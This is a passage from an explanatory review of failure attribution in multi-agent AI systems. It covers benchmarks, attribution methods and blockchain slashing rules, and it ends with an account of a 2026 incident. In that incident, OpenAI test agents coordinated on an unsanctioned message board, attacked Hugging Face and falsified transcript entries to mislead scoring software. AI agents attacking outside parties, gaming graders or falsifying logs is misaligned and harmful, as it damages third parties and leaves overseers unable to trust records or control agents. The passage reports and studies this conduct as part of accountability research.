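2. It draws a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from one step to a later one if the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and the earlier one was enough to bring it about. From this graph it proposes a culprit.
3. It checks the proposal against neighbouring steps. A model rewrites the log with the first step corrected, then the first two, and so on, and predicts the final answer each time. Each step gets credit for the improvement its correction adds.

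In one log, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions for a programming puzzle, the coordinator passed them on, and an assistant made up an answer from them. The method identified the assistant as the faulty agent because correcting its step improved the predicted answer the most. A model predicts the effect of each correction, and nobody reruns the agents to check. The method also requires the correct answer and takes about 300 seconds per log, compared with 15 seconds for a single reading.

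To save time, *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores the steps without generating text. Zhu reports that it has better step accuracy on Who&When than methods based on language models and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them.

Newer models have also raised scores without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several models from 2026 directly. The table compares results on Who&When.

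| Investigator | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once, no answer given | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| AgenTracer's trained model, no answer given | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| DCFA with DeepSeek-R1, answer given | not reported | 53.2% | not reported | 22.4% |
| DCFA with GPT-5, answer given | not reported | 47.6% | not reported | 24.1% |
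| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The rows are not strictly ranked, because the conditions differ. The percentages in the last three rows are also consistent with a test on 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark. If so, the two Claude models differ by a single log in the last column. But the rise since 2025 is far too large to be explained by chance results on a few logs.

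Zheng, Wu and colleagues argue that models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of seven small models, and it found the step in 37% to 48% of the short logs, far more often than the models' own answers did. This comparison favours the classifier, which was trained with labelled logs from the same benchmark and may have learned where errors usually occur.

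They also conclude that larger models are not reliably better at the task, but their figures for long logs suggest otherwise, at least for finding the step. The small models found it in at most 11% of cases when prompted directly, while the five large models from 2026 found it in 25% to 39%.

### What the log has to contain

The logs in Who&When record the agents' outputs but not all of their inputs. In the sales example, a reader who cannot see the planner's instruction to the checker cannot tell whether the checker was supposed to check the date. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When's logs, developers cannot reliably identify the faulty agent from the outputs alone.

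TraceElephant therefore records each agent's full input along with its output. It contains 220 failed logs from three systems, including one that fixes software bugs. Its scores are not comparable with those on Who&When because the two benchmarks use different logs and different definitions of the culprit.

Chen and colleagues let GPT-4o look up any step and gave it the correct answer to the task. GPT-4o named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Withholding only the correct answer lowered them less, to 59.1% and 26.1%.

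Early errors were especially hard to find. In the Magentic-One logs, the investigator located 8% of the early errors but 52% of the late ones. An early mistake in a plan may have no visible effect until many steps later, when it causes a problem for another agent.

### Testing a suspicion by running the task again

An investigator who identifies the faulty step only by reading a log is guessing what would have happened if that step had been corrected. With a working copy of the system, the investigator can test this guess with a *counterfactual re-run*, which means correcting the step and running the task again. The investigator needs a way to restore the system to its state just before the suspected step, including open web pages and files, and a way to recognise success.

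Chen and colleagues had the investigator name up to three suspects, intervened at each suspected step, and checked whether the next three steps improved. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and barely changed agent accuracy. They stopped after three steps because later events depend increasingly on chance, and they do not claim that the correction would have made the whole task succeed.

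*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a log into separate attempts at the task and proposes a culprit for each. It then edits a message or a plan and runs the task from that point to the end. With Magentic-One, this turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the guesses about the culprit and left the rest undecided.

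A successful re-run shows that the edit was enough to rescue the task that time, but not that the edited message came from the agent at fault. DoVer edits only the coordinator's plans and instructions, and a clearer instruction can make up for another agent's weakness. Ma and colleagues also found that several quite different edits could each repair the same failure.

Chance can also mislead an investigator. Suppose the sales team would get the right answer in one out of five runs without any correction. AgenTracer's labelling procedure starts at step 1 and stops at the first success, so if it made a harmless change to the planner's request, it would label the planner as the faulty agent one time in five. A careful investigator would also run the unchanged task several times and compare the success rates.

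### When the annotators disagree

Accuracy is scored against expert labels that are treated as correct, but experts often disagree about which agent caused the failure. In Who&When, the three experts were each unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they discussed those cases until they agreed. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

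Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the logs in Who&When and found the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts, each with its own error. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, a coordinator told a web-browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and that agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

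Uncertain labels limit the score even an ideal investigator can reach. Suppose each of the 14 uncertain logs has two equally defensible culprits. An investigator who always names one of them will match the label in about half of these logs. Even with the other 15 logs all correct, the investigator will score about 22 out of 29, or 76%.

Uncertain labels can also put two investigators in the wrong order. On the 15 logs with clear labels, GPT-5 found the faulty step in 53% of cases and GPT-4o in 44%. On the 14 logs with uncertain labels, GPT-5 scored 7% and GPT-4o 24%. Across all 29 logs, GPT-4o comes out ahead, with about 34% against 31%, despite doing worse on the clearly labeled ones. With so few logs, this reversal could be due to chance, but it shows that a small difference in the total score is weak evidence that one investigator is better.

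*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreement between annotators instead of resolving it. Three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The benchmark ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and tests whether a model can find the experts' various answers and justify them.

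In and colleagues conclude that low scores on earlier benchmarks mostly reflect flawed labels rather than weak models. This probably understates the models' weakness. GPT-4o and GPT-5 still missed the step about half the time in the logs that Ma and colleagues considered clear, and accepting several answers makes it easier to be right by luck.

### When several agents act at once

The decisive-error definition suits work that agents pass from one to the next, and the benchmarks assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption but accepts that several agents in one log may each meet the definition.

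In the permission case, correcting any one of the three approvals would have stopped the change, so all three were decisive errors. The agents voted at the same time, so none was the earliest. If the log lists votes in order of arrival, a program that applies the definition literally will mark whichever agent answered first as the faulty one.

Suppose D had also approved. Correcting one vote would leave three approvals, and the change would still pass. By the definition, no agent made a decisive error, even though all four approved a harmful change. Chockler and Halpern's graded measure of responsibility covers both cases. When no single correction can reverse a failure, DCFA chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure the most. But all four votes count equally, so this rule doesn't single out any of them.

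Researchers have begun to allow for more than one faulty agent. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that the answer, usually one agent and one step, could instead be a set of agents or a chain of causes. *ASCon* (2026) already asks for a list of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. An investigator could also correct several votes together. In the unanimous case, correcting any two votes would have stopped the change, so the investigator would learn that two agents had to judge better, but not which two.

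The usual definition is more useful for errors made before the vote. Suppose a fifth agent had prepared the evidence and left out a policy clause that all the voters needed. Correcting that omission might have changed every vote, and an investigator could find it by reading the log. The omission would also be the most useful thing to fix.

### What a verdict is good for

An unreliable verdict can still help an engineer who will check it before acting. In the permission case, if a model that read all the logs pointed to A, the engineer would start with A's log and could test the verdict with a re-run. If the model was wrong, the engineer would lose some time.

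Methods that are often wrong about individual logs can still identify which agent causes the most failures overall, as all three original methods did on the long logs in Who&When. A company could count a method's verdicts across many logs to decide which agent to improve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fed their trained model's explanations back to failing systems and report performance gains of 4.8% to 14.2%.

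Penalising an agent's operator on the basis of a verdict is harder to justify. Even Claude Opus 5, which has the highest agent accuracy in the table, named the wrong agent in five of the 28 long logs. The benchmarks also contain only failures, each with at least one labelled culprit, and the all-at-once prompt in Who&When tells the model to name an agent even if none made an obvious mistake. The scores therefore don't measure how often an investigator would blame an agent when none was at fault.

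The agents in these logs were ordinary systems trying to answer questions, with no reason to mislead an investigator. A misaligned agent could write messages that shift suspicion to another agent. A tamper-evident log would preserve those messages as written, and the investigator might believe them.

These verdicts don't prove which agent was at fault, because each of these methods can wrongly identify an honest agent as faulty. An outsider who repeats the analysis learns only that the same model gives the same verdict on the same log. Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as a diagnostic tool "rather than an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability", and want people to make the final assessment.

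## Deployed systems, from blockchain penalties to an agent incident

An engineer can treat an uncertain verdict as a hint, but some deployed systems punish faults automatically. The best-known are proof-of-stake blockchains, whose voting agents, called *validators*, are ordinary programs rather than AI agents. Each validator's operator deposits money as a *stake*, and the network takes some of it if the validator breaks certain rules, a penalty known as *slashing*. Lewis-Pye and colleagues note that validators may break the protocol for profit, and that confiscating stake can deter them and fund compensation for their victims.

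### Losing stake for signing twice

Tendermint has secured the Cosmos Hub, one of the larger networks of this kind, since 2019. Validators agree on one block of transactions at a time and vote twice in each round. A validator that can't support the proposed block votes "nil". Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi explain that a validator *double-signs* if it casts two conflicting first votes, or two conflicting second votes, in the same round for the same place in the chain. Votes conflict if they name different blocks, or if one names a block and the other is nil.

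Anyone who holds both votes can submit them for inclusion in a later block. The other validators then check the signatures, and the network destroys part of the culprit's stake.

Votes count in proportion to stake, which changes how many culprits a disagreement exposes. Suppose four validators hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the stake, and a decision needs more than two-thirds. The first two can confirm one block with 70%, and the first, third and fourth can confirm a conflicting one with 70%. Only the first validator signed both, and its 40% satisfies the theorems' requirement that the overlap hold more than a third of the stake.

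This definition of double-signing misses contradictions between rounds, such as a false report about a lock. Ethereum's rules catch some of them. Each vote names an earlier checkpoint that already has a quorum and a later one that the validator wants to confirm. A validator may not cast two different votes for the same later position, or cast one vote that starts before another and ends after it. Suppose a validator votes to go from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4, and then from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 5. The second vote relies on checkpoint 2, although the first shows that the validator already knew of a quorum for checkpoint 3. The two votes are enough to prove the fault because each names the earlier checkpoint it relies on. Ethereum also forbids validators from proposing two different blocks for the same time slot.

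A validator that puts such evidence into a block earns a small reward. The offending validator loses part of its stake and has to leave the network. It loses more if the network penalises many other validators at around the same time, up to its entire stake in the worst case.

### Violations without an attacker

A validator can double-sign by accident if its key is running on two machines. Suppose an operator keeps a standby machine with a copy of the key. The main machine stops answering the operator's monitoring software, so the standby takes over. But the main machine is still voting. It receives the next proposal in time and votes for the block, while the standby receives it too late and votes nil. The network now has two conflicting signatures from one key, the same evidence that an attacker trying to split the network could have produced.

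The rules make no exception for accidents, because other validators can't check the operator's story and any attacker could claim to have made a mistake. The number of penalised validators therefore shows how many broke the rules, but not how many were attacking. Outsiders usually depend on the operator's own account to learn the cause, and an attacker would have every reason to lie.

The amount of stake involved can suggest whether double-signing was deliberate. A validator with 1% of the stake can't split the network by double-signing alone, so a mistake is the more likely explanation, though this is only an inference.

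Ethereum's larger penalty for simultaneous violations relies on a similar inference. A coordinated attack needs many validators, so those taking part lose far more than a validator that double-signs alone. But one operator may run hundreds of validators with the same software and settings, and one bad configuration could make all of them double-sign within an hour and incur the higher penalty. The penalty gives operators a good reason to vary their setups, but simultaneous violations would be a poor way to identify conspirators among copies of one AI model.

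### Losing stake for not voting

Blockchains also penalise validators that don't vote, without requiring proof of guilt. According to Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, Tendermint's original design removes a validator that misses a set number of blocks in a row and may charge it a small fee. The Cosmos SDK, a toolkit for building such chains, counts missed votes over a sliding window of recent blocks. If the window is 1,000 blocks and validators must vote on at least half, for example, it removes a validator that misses 501. The validator stays out for at least a set period and can lose part of its stake.

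This count can also go against a validator that did vote, if the next leader left its vote out of the block. Under Tendermint's original rules, the validator also loses its share of the transaction fees. Tendermint waits briefly after each decision to collect late votes. This helps honest validators that are slow, but a leader can still omit votes deliberately.

Ethereum's *inactivity leak* is meant to restart a stalled network. If the network can't confirm new checkpoints for a while, validators that aren't voting gradually lose stake until the active ones hold two-thirds of what remains. Suppose validators with 60% of the stake are voting and the other 40% are silent. The active validators regain a quorum when the silent ones' stake falls to 30% of the original total, since 60 is two-thirds of 90. By then, each silent validator has lost a quarter of its stake, whether it was sabotaging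 the network or had lost its internet connection.

If the network splits in half for a long time, the leak can lead honest validators to reach different decisions even though nobody has signed two conflicting votes. Each half receives no votes from the other and reduces the other's stake, until each half can confirm blocks by itself. The leak lets Ethereum continue during such a split, but removes the guarantee that a disagreement exposes culprits.

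Lewis-Pye and colleagues regard inactivity leaks as a rule of thumb for holding validators accountable for stalling, and their theorems show when guilt can be proved. Operators agree in advance to pay a penalty for absence whatever the reason, so it can be applied without establishing who was to blame.

A company could charge the operators of AI agents a similar fee, but the fee might make decisions worse because it would penalize operators whose agents take a long time to check a difficult request, but not those whose agents approve everything immediately.

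### An attack by agents under test

Investigators have also had to establish fault in a large incident involving AI agents, without a protocol that defined violations or preserved signed votes. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models find and exploit security weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some found a way to communicate on a shared message board and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

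*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

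Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for a way to trick the scoring software. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this software worked.

The agents coordinated by messages, and the investigators describe no formal vote. The agents did develop informal customs, such as posting "HOLD" to ask others to wait, "GO" to approve an action and "VETO" to block one. In one case, an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent, which had played a leading part in the attack, vetoed the idea as a form of deception, and the first agent dropped it.

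The agents sometimes treated silence as consent. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. The lack of a veto doesn't show that the other agents approved the plan, or even that they had read the message.

This is one incident, from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards. It shows what problems an investigation can face, but not how often groups of agents behave like this or how well an investigator would do in other cases.

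### Separating participants from bystanders

The investigators' main records were a copy of the message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the message board's name.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, then read the transcripts to find agents that had attacked Hugging Face or done something clearly intended to help the attack. This produced the figure of about 700 participants, which includes both agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems and agents that only searched the internet for exposed passwords that might help. An insurer might want to treat these two groups very differently.

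The remaining 500 or so agents used the message board without joining the attack, but few of them seem to have refused to join. Wijk and colleagues report that 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was growing, and that over 90% of these quickly joined. So at most about 50 of the agents that didn't join were active then, and most of the others probably weren't running at the time. The investigators did find one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out.

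To check whether they had the right transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. They found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the investigators estimated that they had a record of slightly over 90% of that activity.

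This check matters because agents could post under any name. One admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. On July 13, some agents began signing their messages to prevent impersonation. By the end of that day, 19 had published keys and posted 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first announced the key, but nothing tied the key to a particular agent. In at least one case, an agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

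OpenAI's own access controls had a similar weakness. Until early July, many agents used the same password for the service where they set up their message boards, so the password alone couldn't show which agent had done what. OpenAI had designed it that way because every agent needed to install software from the service.

### How far the investigators could trust the records

The agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, to misreport what a command had done. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts, and they wanted to hide how they had obtained their answers. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, yet an earlier automated search for deception had missed them. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

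The order of events was also uncertain because the transcripts didn't give a time for each action. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent looked up the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Hundreds of agents were acting at once, so errors like these could matter to an investigator who wants to blame whichever agent made the first mistake.

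The investigators also relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the analysis because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. This used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the attackers had run on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand and found a number of errors, but they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

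The investigators depended on OpenAI, which held the records, chose the period they would study and could remove confidential information from their report. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, starting with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. By the second visit they had about 285, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the agents' activity. They received a much fuller set only on the third visit. They say that they noted anything important that OpenAI removed, and that its staff were helpful. But readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that an investigation on these terms wasn't independent.

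Some evidence came from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had discovered the attack itself and disclosed it on July 16, before anyone knew who was behind it. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those passwords in response to the attack. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the account used to store the files in its own investigation. This match is much stronger evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible than either company's records alone, but it doesn't show which of the 700 agents did what.

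### Blaming an agent, a model or a company

The transcripts provide evidence of intent that a blockchain lacks. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but most went ahead. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring software and only 25 as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

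Hugging Face's view of the agents' motives was similar. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account of the incident, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. But a written chain of thought can be incomplete or misleading, so it can't prove what an agent was trying to do.

It is hard to single out one agent as the cause. One suggested looking for a way into Hugging Face, another found one, and others coordinated the work that followed. The busiest organiser on the board sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, but it wasn't one of the main coordinators of the attack. Agents also copied each other's discoveries within hours. If any one agent had stopped, another might well have taken its place, although nobody has tested this by rerunning the events without that agent.

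The agents' shared model is a more promising explanation. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI also reports that an earlier unsanctioned message board was in use while it trained these agents. This may have taught them to look for such a board, but Wijk and colleagues weren't asked to investigate how the behaviour developed in training.

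Some of the responsibility lies with the people running the tests. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on July 4, staff found that agents had taken control of the service behind the board. Staff replaced the service and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on July 7. By then, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the message board. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

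OpenAI's eventual response didn't depend on identifying which of the 700 agents were most to blame. By July 23 it had shut down nearly all work involving the research model and closely related models, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the research model itself.
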